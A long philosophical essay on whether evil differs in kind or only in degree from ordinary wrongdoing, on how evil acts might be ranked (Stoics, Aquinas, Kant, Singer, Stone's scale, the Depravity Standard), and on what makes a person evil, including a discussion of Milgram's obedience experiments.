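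The famine case shows that a terrible wrong need not be evil. But the comparison with snow works only if evil consists of malice as snow consists of water. The factory owner who poisons fifty villagers to save money bears them no malice. If he does evil, evil cannot consist of malice, and the pupil's delight is not enough to make his silence evil.

But Morton points out that his conclusion doesn't depend on the pupil. A guard who tortures a prisoner for an evening does evil, and the relief worker does not. Yet if a thousand people starve because of the relief worker's drinking, some would say that he has done the greater wrong. If they are right, the guard's act is more evil but less wrong than the relief worker's, so evil cannot simply be the top of a single scale of wrongness.

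### Steiner's test

Philosophers have proposed three tests for a difference in kind. Hillel Steiner's is the strictest. He thinks evil differs in kind from ordinary wrongdoing only if every evil act has some quality that ordinary wrongs completely lack. In *Calibrating Evil* (2002), he says that quality is the pleasure the wrongdoer takes in the act.

Barry, in *Moral Saints, Moral Monsters, and the Mirror Thesis*, quotes Steiner's reasoning for this. Steiner thinks that evil acts mirror supererogatory ones, which are good acts that go beyond what duty requires. He takes a supererogatory act to be right but painful to perform, so its opposite is wrong but pleasant to perform. Even his account of supererogatory acts is doubtful. A passer-by who runs into a burning house to save a stranger has done more than her duty, even if she finds the rescue thrilling.

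The half about evil has trouble with two cases, the killer who takes no joy in killing and the white lie that someone enjoys telling. Barry's versions are a jaded serial killer who keeps killing though he no longer enjoys it, and someone who happily steals a chocolate bar.

Measuring evil by degree, so that the theft is only slightly evil, does not easily save Steiner's definition. Suppose a murder scores 100 for wrongness and the theft scores 1, while the jaded killer gets 0 units of pleasure and the thief gets 5. If we multiply wrongness by pleasure, the murder scores 0 and the theft scores 5, which is absurd. If we add them, the murder scores 100 and the theft scores 6, which is the right order, but the murder then gets a high score even though Steiner's definition does not count an act without pleasure as evil at all.

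Other candidates for the special quality also fail. McGinn's is the intentional destruction of something good, but the boy who kicks over his sister's sandcastle does that, and his act isn't evil. Eve Garrard's requires the wrongdoer to be completely deaf to the victim's need. John, who lets the child drown, does evil even though he is not completely deaf to her need.

The four-part definition also fails Steiner's test, because the office worker's unkind message meets all four conditions. Requiring serious harm excludes the message, but only because it causes less harm, which is a difference of degree. Treating "deliberate, unjustified and seriously harmful" as a single quality that every evil has and no lesser wrong has would not establish a difference in kind, since any definition provides a quality of that sort. By the same reasoning, gales would differ in kind from breezes because only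 gales blow very hard.

### Calder's test

Calder thinks Steiner's test is too demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that two concepts differ in kind if they do not share all their essential properties, meaning the properties something must have to fall under the concept. They differ only in degree if one just requires more of the other's essential properties. Calder argues that an evildoer must intend significant harm, whereas people can do wrong by lying, cheating or taking risks without intending any harm.

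The four-part definition passes this test because it requires evil acts to be deliberate, and an act can be wrong because it is careless. The revised definition also covers harm that the agent knowingly accepts, but it still passes. The drunk son who forgets the morphine does wrong without accepting anyone's pain.

Steiner's and Calder's tests therefore give opposite but compatible results. Evil differs in kind from wrongdoing in general because evil must be deliberate, while wrongdoing can be careless. But evil may differ from a small deliberate cruelty only in the amount of harm.

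Calder's test is easy to pass, however. Russell's definition requires a connection to extreme harm, and an act can be wrong without harming anyone, as when a man breaks a promise to his dead mother. Russell's own theory therefore passes the test, although Russell denies that evil differs from wrong in kind. Some of their dispute must be about what "different in kind" means. They also disagree about evil itself, because Calder thinks an evildoer must have a particular sort of desire and Russell does not.

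Formosa sensibly concludes from disputes like this one that nobody can say whether evil differs in kind from wrong without first saying what makes acts evil and what makes them wrong. Someone who thinks that only harmful consequences make acts wrong or evil has to conclude that the two differ in degree. But someone who thinks that breaking a promise is wrong even when it harms no one, and that evil requires knowingly accepting serious harm, can't treat evil as just a larger amount of whatever makes acts wrong.

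### Liberto and Harrington's test

Hallie Liberto and Fred Harrington (2016) argue that two concepts can differ in more than degree even if they share their essential properties. They suggest that altruistic and heroic acts must both be for the sake of others and involve some sacrifice or risk. But an act is more altruistic the more the agent acts for others' sake, and more heroic the more the agent sacrifices or risks. For example, a woman who gives up an afternoon purely to cheer up a lonely neighbour is very altruistic but hardly heroic. A soldier who crosses a minefield to rescue a comrade, partly because he wants a medal, is very heroic but less altruistic.

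To apply this test to evil, we have to know what makes one act more evil than another. The four-part definition sets conditions for an act to be evil but includes no rule for how evil the act is, so the definition neither passes nor fails the test.

Liberto and Harrington suggest that on a theory like Claudia Card's, which defines evil by intolerable harm, the amount of harm could determine how evil an act is without determining how wrong it is. This is hard to accept, because poisoning fifty people is surely more wrong than poisoning one. Since greater harm makes an act both more evil and more wrong, adding a rule about harm would not help the four-part definition pass the test. The definition would need something that makes an act more evil without making it more wrong.

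### How people use the word

Psychologists can look for such a factor, at least in how people use the words. In *The Cognition of Severe Moral Failure*, Govrin (2018) describes an early study in which Burris and Rempel asked about 200 students to list whatever came to mind when they thought of evil. The answers included intentional harm, Satan, money and the colour black. Burris and Rempel concluded that people call an act evil when it is similar enough to a typical case, which involves harm, intent and no apparent justification. This closely matches the revised definition, except for the degree of harm.

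Govrin thinks that this list is incomplete. He proposes four features that people perceive together when they judge an act evil:

- The perpetrator is far more powerful than the victim.
- The perpetrator seems to have a particular attitude towards the victim's vulnerability.
- The observer cannot understand the perpetrator's point of view.
- The observer and the perpetrator judge the act in irreconcilably different ways afterwards.

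Govrin thinks that a man who shoots a child seems worse than one who shoots an armed policeman, because the difference in power between shooter and victim is greater. He did not run an experiment, and he presents his model of how people recognise evil only as a possible explanation. He also argues that observers are almost always mistaken about what is in the perpetrator's mind, so even if the model is correct, their judgments can be unreliable.

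Govrin believes that philosophers have failed to define evil because people recognise it by comparing it with typical cases, not by checking a list of conditions. But people can recognise things this way even when a strict definition exists. For example, they may picture a grandmother as an old woman with grey hair, although a grandmother is any woman whose child has a child.

In *Pleasure From Another's Pain*, Gromet, Goodwin and Goodman (2016) tested how pleasure, a factor that matters to Steiner, affects judgments of evil. Participants read about people who reacted differently to serious harm suffered by someone else. They judged people who felt pleasure to be both immoral and evil, including observers who had played no part in the harm. Participants could also judge people who had caused the harm to be evil when those people felt only indifference. In a second study, observers who took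 pleasure directly in the harm were judged more harshly than those whose pleasure was indirect. A third study separated the effect of pleasure from that of malevolent desires.

In stories about murderers, participants also supported the death penalty more when the killer felt more pleasure. Their ratings of how evil he was partly explained this, even after the researchers controlled for how likely participants thought he was to reoffend.

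These results partly support Steiner, since pleasure clearly affects whom people call evil. But participants could also judge a person evil for causing harm with indifference, so they did not treat pleasure as necessary. Pleasure also does not seem to be the factor that Liberto and Harrington need, because it made people seem more immoral too. *Feeling Bad About Feeling Good?* reports four experiments with 2,039 participants in total. In the first, participants judged victims who took revenge more immoral than those who did not, especially if they enjoyed the revenge.

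Disdain may be a better candidate for what distinguishes evil from wrong. Wheat and Goodwin report that, in their unpublished work, making a perpetrator disdainful instead of merely selfish changed people's ratings of evil more than their ratings of wrongness. Participants even called some decisions evil more often than wrong when the decisions had very good consequences but came from disdain for the people affected. In such a case, a mine owner who despises his workers might save hundreds of them by installing ventilation, but only because dead workers are expensive to replace.

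Wheat and Goodwin think such judgments challenge the assumption that every evil act is wrong. But it is hard to see what the mine owner should have done differently, even if he should have felt differently. People who call his decision evil may be condemning him rather than the decision, just as they may be condemning Alex, who secretly enjoys watching Carol suffer.

Wheat and Goodwin (2025) asked 238 American students to read 15 of 20 short descriptions of offences, ranging from accidentally taking someone else's umbrella to malicious murder. The students rated how wrong and how evil each act was on scales from 0 to 6, and recommended punishments. Each extra point for either evil or wrongness, with the other rating held constant, went with a 0.27-point increase in the severity of the recommended punishment.

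The clearest contrast was in whether the students thought the offender could be rehabilitated. Each extra point for evil lowered this rating by 0.21 points, while wrongness made practically no difference (−0.01). Only evil had a statistically significant relation to support for the death penalty, but the two estimates were close (0.06 and 0.03), so this is weak evidence of a contrast.

The students evidently did not treat "evil" and "wrong" as synonyms, but this is compatible with Russell's view. A student who gives an armed robbery 6 out of 6 for wrongness cannot rate a murder by torture any higher, but she can give the robbery 2 for evil and the murder 6. Her ratings of evil would then help predict the punishments she recommends, even if she used "evil" to mean only "extremely wrong". Wheat and Goodwin say that their results do not settle whether the difference is one of kind or degree.

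Better studies could avoid this problem, for example by giving participants a scale of wrongness with no upper limit, but they still could not show that people apply the word "evil" correctly. When people classed whales as fish, a careful survey would have recorded that belief without making it true. Biologists could correct the mistake by examining whales, but philosophers can examine evil only through people's considered judgments about particular acts. If most people still call the jaded killer's murders evil after hearing Steiner's argument, that is a good reason to think that Steiner has defined something else.

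## How evils might be ranked and measured

Poisoning fifty villagers seems more evil than poisoning one, but the revised definition separates evil acts from other acts without giving a way to rank the evil ones. The Stoics, a school of philosophers founded in Athens around 300 BC, would have rejected any such ranking because they held that all wrong acts are equally wrong.

### The Stoic claim that all wrongs are equal

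The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius says that Zeno, who founded Stoicism, and Chrysippus, the school's third head, both held that all wrongs are equal. They reasoned that because one true statement cannot be truer than another, one wrong cannot be greater than another. In the same way, a man one furlong from the Egyptian town of Canopus is no more in Canopus than a man a hundred furlongs away.

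Sententiae Antiquae's *Drowning and a Puppy's First Sight* (2019) quotes two images from a dialogue by the Roman statesman Cicero. A drowning man just below the surface can no more breathe than one at the bottom, and a puppy about to open its eyes sees no more than a newborn. The images illustrate the claim that someone who has made progress towards virtue is as miserable as someone who has made none. They are about people's lives rather than single acts, but they rely on the same idea that some things are all or nothing.

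Two men can both be outside Canopus although one is a few minutes' walk away and the other is much farther. Similarly, two acts can both be evil although one is much worse. If the Stoics were right, a burglar deciding whether to tie up a witness or kill her would be choosing between equal wrongs.

In *De Finibus*, Cicero has the politician Cato argue the Stoic view that all wrongs are equally bad, then answers him. The Stoics said that when none of a set of lyres is in tune, all are equally out of tune. Cicero replies that all of them are out of tune, but some may be further out than others. The Stoics also said that a pilot who wrecks his ship blunders equally whether it is carrying straw or gold, and that beating a slave unjustly is therefore as bad as beating a parent. Cicero answers that the cargo has no bearing on how well the pilot steers, but the victim's identity does affect a person's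 duty. Few people would now accept his example, but his point holds if we compare slapping someone with stabbing them.

Cicero also argues that the puppy comparison leads to an absurd conclusion. The Stoics did not think Plato had reached complete wisdom, so by their reasoning he was as blind as Phalaris, a tyrant notorious for roasting people alive in a bronze bull. Diogenes Laertius names two Stoics, Heraclides of Tarsus and Athenodorus, who also denied that offences are equal.

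A narrower version of the Stoic claim is easier to defend. Rönnedal (2016), in *Transgressions Are Equal, and Right Actions Are Equal*, uses a formal logic of obligation to prove that refraining from one wrong is as good as refraining from another. In outline, the proof goes like this:

1. An act is forbidden if nobody does it in any of the best possible worlds.
2. Two things are equally good if, among the best worlds where at least one of them happens, some include the first and some include the second.
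3. Stealing an apple and killing your partner are both forbidden.
4. So you do neither in any of the best worlds.
5. So not stealing the apple is as good as not killing your partner.

But the theft could be much less bad than the murder. To compare the acts themselves, we would have to consider the best worlds in which you commit at least one of them, and in those worlds you might steal the apple and kill nobody. Rönnedal accepts that his logic does not prove that wrong acts are equally bad, and only that stronger claim would make it impossible to rank evils.

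### Aquinas's reply

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas thought that the Stoics had confused two kinds of absence. Death is a complete absence of life, so a man is no less dead the day after he dies than a year later. Sickness is only a partial absence of health, so it can be mild or severe. Aquinas argues in the *Summa Theologiae* that wrongdoing is only a partial departure from reason, so it also has degrees. Some reason always remains, since even a torturer has to plan, wait and remember what he is doing.

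*Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of another work by Aquinas, includes a further argument that all wrongs are equally bad, which compares a wrongdoer to a boxer who loses by leaving the ring, however far he steps. But boxing ignores the distance because a match needs a clear result. A court may also need a clear line between guilty and not guilty, and it can still give a murderer a longer sentence than a thief.

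Aquinas ranks wrongs by what they attack. He says a disease of the heart is more dangerous than other diseases because life depends on the heart. Likewise, murder is worse than theft because possessions exist for the sake of people. He argues that blasphemy is worse still, because people exist for the sake of God. An atheist must reject that step, and many believers would hesitate to call a blasphemer worse than the men who murdered James Byrd. So people can agree that wrongs have degrees and still disagree about what makes one worse than another.

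### Kant's three grades

Kant ranked evil by the state of a person's will, from frailty through impurity to wickedness. Suppose three people each find a wallet full of cash. Nina wants to return it because that is right, but she gives in to temptation and spends the money. Omar returns it partly because it is right and partly because he hopes for a reward. Ruth returns it only for the reward, and would have kept it if it had held more money. On Kant's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, Nina is frail, Omar is impure and Ruth is wicked. Ruth therefore has the worst will, even though only Nina has done anything wrong.

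Most contemporary theorists reject this ranking because it ignores how much harm people do and the details of why they do it. The encyclopedia compares torturing someone for pleasure with telling the truth to gain a good reputation. Both acts put self-love ahead of morality, so on Kant's view they show equally evil wills.

Kant can reply that he was asking what people put first, not how bad their acts are, and that he used "evil" for any will that is not fully good. That defence is fair, but it means that his grades can't rank evil acts in the narrow sense. Major Trapp, who ordered the massacre of 1,500 people and wept over it, may have been frail, since he seemed to know that he should refuse but could not bring himself to. If so, Kant's scheme would rank him as less evil than Ruth, who gave back a wallet.

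### Singer's levels

Marcus Singer places "evil" at the end of a scale of condemnation that begins with "mischievous" and "naughty" and passes through "spiteful", "cruel" and "wicked". But he also thinks that evil itself has levels, depending on how the agent regards what he is doing. Singer names four:

- **Malignant evil:** the agent knows that the act is evil and does it for that reason.
- **Ruthless evil:** he knows that it is evil and doesn't care.
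- **Fanatical evil:** he would call the same treatment evil if his own people suffered it, but not when others do.
- **Egoistic evil:** he knows that it is evil but does it for some other reason, such as his own convenience.

Singer considers two more levels and removes both. One is for people who do something bad for a greater good after weighing everything fairly, and the other is for people who believe what they are doing is good.

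He puts malignant evil above ruthless evil and treats egoistic evil as secondary, but it is less clear where he would put fanatical evil. The levels also overlap, which makes them awkward for ranking evildoers, though they still work for describing them. The factory owner who poisons a river to save money is both ruthless and egoistic, because he doesn't care about the villagers and is acting for his own convenience.

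Singer's levels also have a problem with harm. He requires every evil act to cause immense suffering, but any suffering beyond that threshold doesn't affect the act's level. Someone who tortures one stranger because doing so is evil would therefore rank above a dictator who starves a million people for his own convenience.

Singer admits that it is practically impossible to be certain of anyone's motives, including one's own, and that he sees no way to prove any act malignant. He still compares two of Byrd's murderers, saying that one expressed some remorse, while the other cursed Byrd's family and was "even more evil". This is a ranking of the men rather than their acts, since both had done the same thing to Byrd and later remorse cannot make the murder itself less evil.

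### Which conditions come in amounts

Harm comes in amounts, which can be measured by the number of victims, the intensity of their pain, or how long it lasts. These measures can conflict. It is hard to say whether torturing one man for a week does more harm than torturing a hundred men for an hour. Any single score for harm is therefore a compromise between them.

Intention comes in steps, from aiming at harm, to knowingly accepting it, to knowingly accepting a grave risk of it. The last step also varies in degree, since pointing a revolver at someone is worse with five bullets in the cylinder than with one.

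Aquinas thought that intention also affects how much a harm should count. The size of the harm makes the wrong worse directly if the person intends it, but only indirectly if they merely foresee it. His example is a man who knowingly tramples crops while taking a short cut across a field to meet a lover. The man doesn't want to ruin the crops, but the more damage he is willing to do, the more strongly he must be set on doing wrong.

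How much a person is to blame for a wrong depends partly on how well they understand moral reasons. A ten-year-old who torments a smaller child is less to blame than an adult would be, because he understands less. Aquinas similarly thinks that ignorance makes a wrong less serious because it weakens a person's judgment, and that fear does so because it makes the will less free. Above the normal adult level, however, extra understanding seems to make little difference. A professor of ethics who murders his wife is also a hypocrite, but his crime is no more evil than the same murder by a plumber.

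Empathy also has degrees, so "without empathy" in the original definition is ambiguous. It could mean exactly zero on Baron-Cohen's scale of zero to six degrees of empathy, but then a torturer who felt any pity at all would not be doing evil. It could mean "with very little empathy", in which case someone has to choose a cut-off. Or it could mean "with less empathy than the victim's suffering called for", but almost everyone who knowingly does serious harm would meet that condition.

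The revised definition leaves out empathy, but empathy might still help to rank evil acts. An act could count as more evil the less pity the agent feels. But pity like Trapp's can also make a decision seem worse, because it suggests that the agent understood what he was doing to his victims. A ranking is better off without pity until someone can say whether it should make an act count as more or less evil.

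### A worked ranking

Suppose we rate three people from 0 to 10 for harm and for intent, using invented scores. A torturer gets 6 for harm and 10 for intent, because he hurts one man terribly and wants to. An official who knowingly lets a famine kill thousands gets 10 for harm but only 5 for intent, because he accepts the deaths without aiming at them. A bully who torments a classmate for months gets 2 for harm, just enough to count as serious, and 8 for intent.

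The scores for harm and intent can be multiplied or combined in a weighted average. If harm has a weight of 0.7 and intent 0.3, a torturer who scores 6 for harm and 10 for intent has a weighted average of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2.

| | Harm | Intent | Total with harm at 0.7 | Total with harm at 0.3 | Harm × intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torturer | 6 | 10 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 60 |
| Official | 10 | 5 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 50 |
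| Bully | 2 | 8 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 16 |

The torturer outranks the bully whatever the weights, because he scores higher for both harm and intent. The official outranks the torturer if harm has a weight above 5/9 (about 0.56), but below that the torturer ranks higher.

If harm had a weight below about 0.27, the bully would rank as more evil than the official. Nobody should accept that tormenting a classmate is more evil than letting thousands of people starve, so the weight must be higher, but it could still be above or below 5/9.

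The scores are as debatable as the weights. Someone who thinks that knowingly accepting a death is almost as bad as wanting it might give the official 9 for intent instead of 5. The official would then outrank the torturer whether harm is weighted at 0.7 (9.7 to 7.2) or 0.3 (9.3 to 8.8).

Multiplying has a clear advantage over adding if intent is a necessary condition for evil, because an act without intent then scores 0. The careless factory owner, who never wondered what was in his waste, might score 9 for harm and 0 for intent. Adding, with harm weighted at 0.7, gives him 6.3, well above the bully's 3.8, even though he hasn't done evil.

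But multiplying can also give an evil act a score of 0. A man whose bomb fails because the explosive is damp causes no harm, so he gets 0. We can correct this by scoring the harm that such an act would normally do. If we also multiplied by a score for lack of empathy, a commander who ordered a massacre would get 0 if he felt enough pity for his victims. Multiplying therefore gives sensible results only if every factor is necessary for evil.

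Multiplying the scores also involves a choice of weights, because plain multiplication treats harm and intent as equally important. To make harm count for more, we could raise it to the power of 0.7 and intent to the power of 0.3 before multiplying, which gives the torturer about 7.0 and the official about 8.1. If we swap the powers, the torturer gets about 8.6 and the official about 6.2.

### When neither act is worse

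If we don't choose weights, we can rank one act above another only when it is at least as bad in every respect and worse in at least one. This gives a partial order, a ranking that puts some pairs in order but not others. The torturer ranks above the bully, but we can't rank the official against either.

That is too cautious, since the official is surely worse than the bully. A better rule is to rank two acts whenever all reasonable weights put them in the same order. If the reasonable weights for harm run from 0.3 to 0.7, the official always ranks as worse than the bully, though only narrowly at 0.3. The torturer and the official remain unranked relative to each other.

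Acts that can't be ranked against each other need not be equally evil. Suppose the torturer and the official were exactly equal. If the torturer had carried on for another minute, his act would have been slightly worse, and so worse than the official's. Yet the extra minute probably wouldn't settle the matter for someone who couldn't decide between them before. The philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treats this sort of result as the mark of incommensurability, where neither of two things is better than the other and they aren't equal either.

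It is more likely that the torturer and the official have no complete ranking than that we just don't know which act is worse. Ignorance could also explain the puzzle, since someone who can't tell which of two distant mountains is taller will still be unsure after a climber adds a stone to one of them, even though one is taller. But we know how to measure mountains, and nobody has suggested a way to measure how much harm makes up for a given amount of malice.

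We can compare wrongs of different kinds, even incommensurable ones, when one is much worse than the other. Aquinas considers the objection that sins of different kinds cannot be compared at all, and points out that murder is worse than theft.

### Grades of homicide

Criminal law avoids part of the problem when it ranks homicides. The victim dies in every case, so the harm is roughly constant and the law can grade killings by the killer's state of mind.

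In 1794, Pennsylvania divided murder into degrees and kept the death penalty only for the first, which included premeditated killings. Many other American states adopted similar schemes. Typically, a planned killing is first-degree murder and other intentional killings are second-degree murder. Killing in the heat of passion after serious provocation is voluntary manslaughter, and killing through recklessness or gross negligence may be involuntary manslaughter.

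The English judge James Fitzjames Stephen argued in 1883 that premeditation is a poor guide to wickedness. He imagined a man who sees a boy sitting on a bridge and, out of sheer cruelty, pushes him into the river to drown. The man planned nothing, but his act is as wicked as many planned murders. A husband who kills his dying wife because she begs him to may agonise for weeks first. Hardly anyone would think him worse than the man on the bridge, though he premeditated the killing far more.

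Jurors must also be able to tell the states of mind apart. In *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Francis Shen and colleagues gave ordinary Americans short descriptions of harmful acts. They could usually distinguish purposeful harm from negligent or blameless harm, but had trouble distinguishing knowing from reckless harm. That is worrying because in some states this distinction can separate murder from manslaughter.

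Many American laws add a further grade for the worst murders. *The Depravity Standard I*, by Welner, O'Malley and colleagues, reviews laws that allow harsher sentences for crimes that are "heinous", "atrocious", "cruel" or "depraved", and examines whether courts apply these words fairly. In *Godfrey v. Georgia* (1980), a man had shot his wife and mother-in-law, who both died instantly, and a jury sentenced him to death because it found the murders "outrageously or wantonly vile". The US Supreme Court overturned the sentence because an ordinary person could describe almost any murder that way, so the phrase didn't distinguish the worst murders from the rest.

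### Stone's 22 levels

The American forensic psychiatrist Michael Stone tried to make finer distinctions. He read several hundred biographies of murderers and other violent criminals and sorted the criminals into 22 levels of evil, which he describes in *The Anatomy of Evil* (2009). He also used the scale on the television series *Most Evil*.

Level 1 is for people who kill in self-defence and level 2 for jealous lovers who kill in a fit of passion. Psychopathic criminals fill most of the upper half. Level 22, the highest, is for psychopathic murderers whose main motive is to torture their victims. Just below them are psychopaths who inflict extreme torture but are not known to have killed anyone. They rank above "cold-blooded" psychopaths who commit several murders, so Stone doesn't rank people only by how many they kill.

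Stone's scale puts torture at the top, which fits most people's judgments, but it combines motive, personality and type of crime in a single ranking. Jealous lovers appear at level 2, and those with psychopathic features at level 9. Two men could therefore shoot their unfaithful wives in the same way and for the same reason, yet be ranked seven levels apart because of their personalities. Stone thinks psychopathy makes a killer worse, whereas some philosophers think it makes him less responsible.

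The lowest level of the scale is odd too, since it is for justified self-defence, which isn't evil. Because Stone only covers crimes in peacetime, an official who lets thousands of people starve has no obvious level. The scale is better understood as a way of classifying violent criminals than as a ranking of everything evil.

Stone does not seem to have published a test of whether independent raters would assign the same cases to the same levels. Such a test is important because two raters may agree about everything a killer did and still place him at different levels. One who thinks him "egocentric" may choose level 10, while one who thinks him fully psychopathic may choose level 11 or higher.

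### The Depravity Standard

Michael Welner, another forensic psychiatrist, designed the Depravity Standard to help courts decide which crimes, rather than which criminals, are the worst. The Depravity Standard's *About This Research* explains that the standard considers what a person planned and did, and ignores diagnoses such as psychopathy. It would therefore not rate the two jealous husbands' crimes differently merely because one was a psychopath.

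Welner's team drew its first 15 items from what American courts had already counted as signs of depravity. As The Depravity Standard's *What we're doing* describes, Welner then showed fictitious homicides to people at law and forensic science lectures and asked what would make each crime the "worst of the worst". Their answers expanded the list to 26 items, and the team later settled on 25. The items include intending to disfigure the victim permanently, prolonging the victim's suffering, taking pleasure in the crime and being indifferent to its effects.

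The researchers then tested the items on real cases. The Forensic Panel's *The Depravity Standard III* reports that two groups of trained raters agreed closely on each of the 25 items. The researchers also asked 1,273 Americans to rate each item's depravity from 1 to 100, and applied the items to 770 case files. For a separate version covering nonfatal violent crimes, they used 393 files to check that each item appeared in only a minority of cases. This check is a sensible response to the problem in *Godfrey*, because an item that appeared in every file would not distinguish any crime from the others.

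High agreement shows that people can use the definitions consistently, but it doesn't show that the items measure evil. It is also unclear whether busy lawyers and jurors would agree as well as trained raters do. Ismail and Looman (2016), in *Field Inter-Rater Reliability of the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised*, note that researchers using this well-known test for psychopathy agree strongly, but that there is less support for its reliability in applied settings. Welner is chairman of The Forensic Panel, which developed the Depravity Standard, so tests by independent teams would be especially useful.

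Another difficulty is that public ratings may differ between countries. Welner told Crime Library that British people were less likely than Americans to consider certain features of a crime depraved. If a score depends on public opinion, the same murder could be rated more depraved in the United States than in Britain. That may be acceptable for a sentencing guide, since each country makes its own laws, but it seems less acceptable for a measure of evil, since the victim suffers just as much in either country.

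A survey of single items also can't settle how to combine them. Suppose one murder has a single feature that people rate at 90, and another has three features rated at 40 each. The second murder is worse if we add the ratings, since its total is 120, but the first is worse if we go by the worst feature. Asking more people to rate the features would not solve this problem, which is the same one raised by the torturer and the official.

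Some psychiatrists object to any attempt to measure evil. Robert Simon argued in 2003 that forensic psychiatrists should not testify about evil. James Knoll argued in 2008 that nobody can define evil scientifically, because it is a moral idea with religious roots and does not exist in nature. Welner replies that courts already ask judges and juries to decide whether a crime was heinous or depraved, and give them little guidance. This is a good reason to give jurors a list of specific things to look for, but a weaker reason to give them a numerical score, which could make a moral judgment look like a scientific finding.

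A numerical score could be especially misleading in cases involving young offenders. Welner and DeLisi (2022), in *The Depravity Standard and individualized assessment*, propose using the standard when courts reconsider the sentences of people who committed murder as juveniles. It could help a judge compare one fifteen-year-old's actions with those of others. But a detailed record of a boy's cruelty may be weak evidence of how well he understood the reasons against it, and the judge would have to assess that separately.

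## Calling a person evil, and the case against the word

A judge can decide that a murder was depraved without deciding that the murderer is an evil person. The revised definition of evil applies only to acts, so it also doesn't settle whether a person is evil. But people call Hitler evil as well as the Holocaust, and they seem to mean more than that he did evil things.

### From evil acts to an evil person

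Philosophers test their accounts of evil persons on three difficult cases. The harmless sadist enjoys other people's suffering but never causes any. The spree killer broods over an attack for years, then kills a dozen people in one afternoon. Bob, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, often tortures children because he loves doing it, but he is also compassionate towards old people and volunteers at a care home.

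John Kekes thinks evil people are regular sources of evil, which explains why they deserve such strong condemnation. On this view, Bob is evil, but the harmless sadist, who does no evil, is not, and neither is the spree killer, who committed all his evil acts in one afternoon.

In *Ethics, Evil, and Fiction* (1997), Colin McGinn defines an evil character as one that gets pleasure from other people's pain and pain from their pleasure. The harmless sadist and Bob qualify, but the spree killer may not, since he might shoot people without enjoying it. A driver who routinely runs pedestrians over because he doesn't care whether they live wouldn't qualify either. McGinn's account also seems too harsh on a man who can't help feeling pleasure when he sees someone in pain and is horrified by his own reaction. The encyclopedia compares condemning him to blaming someone for a knee-jerk reflex.

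Daniel Haybron requires much more before a person counts as evil. His *Consistency of character and the character of evil* describes evil people as having no "good side". They almost never feel concern for others, and nothing moves them to do what is right. On this view, Bob isn't evil, because he cares about the residents of the care home.

Haybron defends this sort of verdict with two fictional characters, whom Barry discusses in *Extremity of Vice and the Character of Evil*. Tony Soprano, the gangster in the television series, kills two men he had called his best friends, but he loves his daughter and sometimes regrets what he does. Chad, in the film *In the Company of Men*, joins a colleague in courting a deaf woman so that they can both abandon her, simply because he wants to hurt someone. Haybron thinks only Chad is evil, because Soprano fits in reasonably well with his family and sometimes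 disappoints decent people, who would expect nothing better of an evil man.

Barry replies that only observation could show whether evil people get along with decent ones. He suspects that people hope the two can't get along, because it would be uncomfortable to have liked an evil man. Haybron's verdict is also hard to accept. Chad is loathsome, but it would be strange to call him evil and not use the word for a man who murders his friends.

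Luke Russell thinks an evil person is someone strongly disposed to do evil when free to do what they want. This definition includes Bob, and it can include the spree killer, who may have been ready to kill for years before he did it. Dispositions also explain why an evil man would still be evil if he were stranded alone on an island. After twenty years of looking for food, he might have stopped thinking about hurting people, but if he attacked the first sailor who landed, nobody would say he had just become evil again.

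| | Harmless sadist | Spree killer | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular evildoing (Kekes) | Not evil | Not evil | Evil |
| Pleasure in others' pain (McGinn) | Evil | Only if he enjoys pain | Evil |
| No good side (Haybron) | Only if he has no good side | Only if he has no good side | Not evil |
| Strong disposition to evil acts (Russell) | Not evil | Evil if the disposition was strong | Evil |

The harmless sadist seems to be a problem for Russell, although Russell also allows that evil feelings can help make a person evil. In *Evil Actions, Evildoers, and Evil People*, Barry defends the link with action by looking more closely at dispositions. A crystal vase in bubble wrap won't break if someone drops it, but it is still fragile. Similarly, a paralysed man who spends his life hating everyone around him may still be disposed to do evil.

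Barry then imagines a sadist who is tied up in front of screens showing people being tortured, and enjoys every minute. He finds it hard to imagine that a man who takes so much pleasure in suffering would never press a button to prolong it, if he only had to move his hand an inch. But it is easy to imagine a sadist with scruples, who longs to press the button and refuses because he knows it would be wrong. It would be unfair to call him evil for horrible desires that he successfully resists, whereas a sadist who would press the button is evil even if he never gets the chance.

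### Milgram's experiments

Russell adds the words "when he is free to do what he wants" because many ordinary people do terrible things under pressure. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram began at Yale University in 1961.

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram describes a version of his experiment with 40 men who had volunteered for a study of memory. Each man taught word pairs to a "learner" in another room, who was Milgram's accomplice. Whenever the learner made a mistake, the experimenter told the teacher to give him a stronger electric shock, using a row of 30 switches marked from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped answering. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter was supposed to use up to four set phrases, ending with "You have no other choice,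 you must go on." Of the 40 men, 26 (65 per cent) went on to 450 volts. Many sweated, trembled and stuttered as they did so.

Milgram ran more than twenty versions of his experiment, and obedience varied greatly. When the teacher had to force the learner's hand onto a metal plate, 30 per cent went to the end. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 versions with 740 participants and found that 43.6 per cent obeyed fully, so the famous figure of 65 per cent is not typical of the series.

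Milgram's archive at Yale has raised more serious doubts. Gina Perry listened to recordings of the sessions for *Behind the Shock Machine* (2013) and found that the experimenter often abandoned his script and pressed reluctant people much harder than Milgram had reported. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020), Perry and colleagues examined an unpublished analysis by one of Milgram's assistants. People who fully believed the learner was in pain were more likely to refuse. Some of those who obeyed may therefore have suspected nobody was getting hurt, in which case they were not knowingly accepting serious harm.

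Disbelief can't explain all of the obedience, since just over half of the participants in Milgram's follow-up survey said they had fully believed the shocks were real, and many others thought they probably were. The archive makes it doubtful that most people would knowingly electrocute a stranger on request. But even if only one person in five would, evil people would be far more common than most people suppose, unless it takes more than a disposition to obey in Milgram's laboratory to make someone evil.

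Russell therefore excludes what people do when someone deceives, threatens, coerces or presses them. Todd Calder doubts that this exclusion is necessary. Most of Milgram's participants were surprised and upset, and might well have refused to come back for a second session. If so, they had no strong disposition to give people shocks. But if a participant had happily returned every week to shock another stranger, it isn't obvious that the experimenter's instructions would mean he wasn't an evil person.

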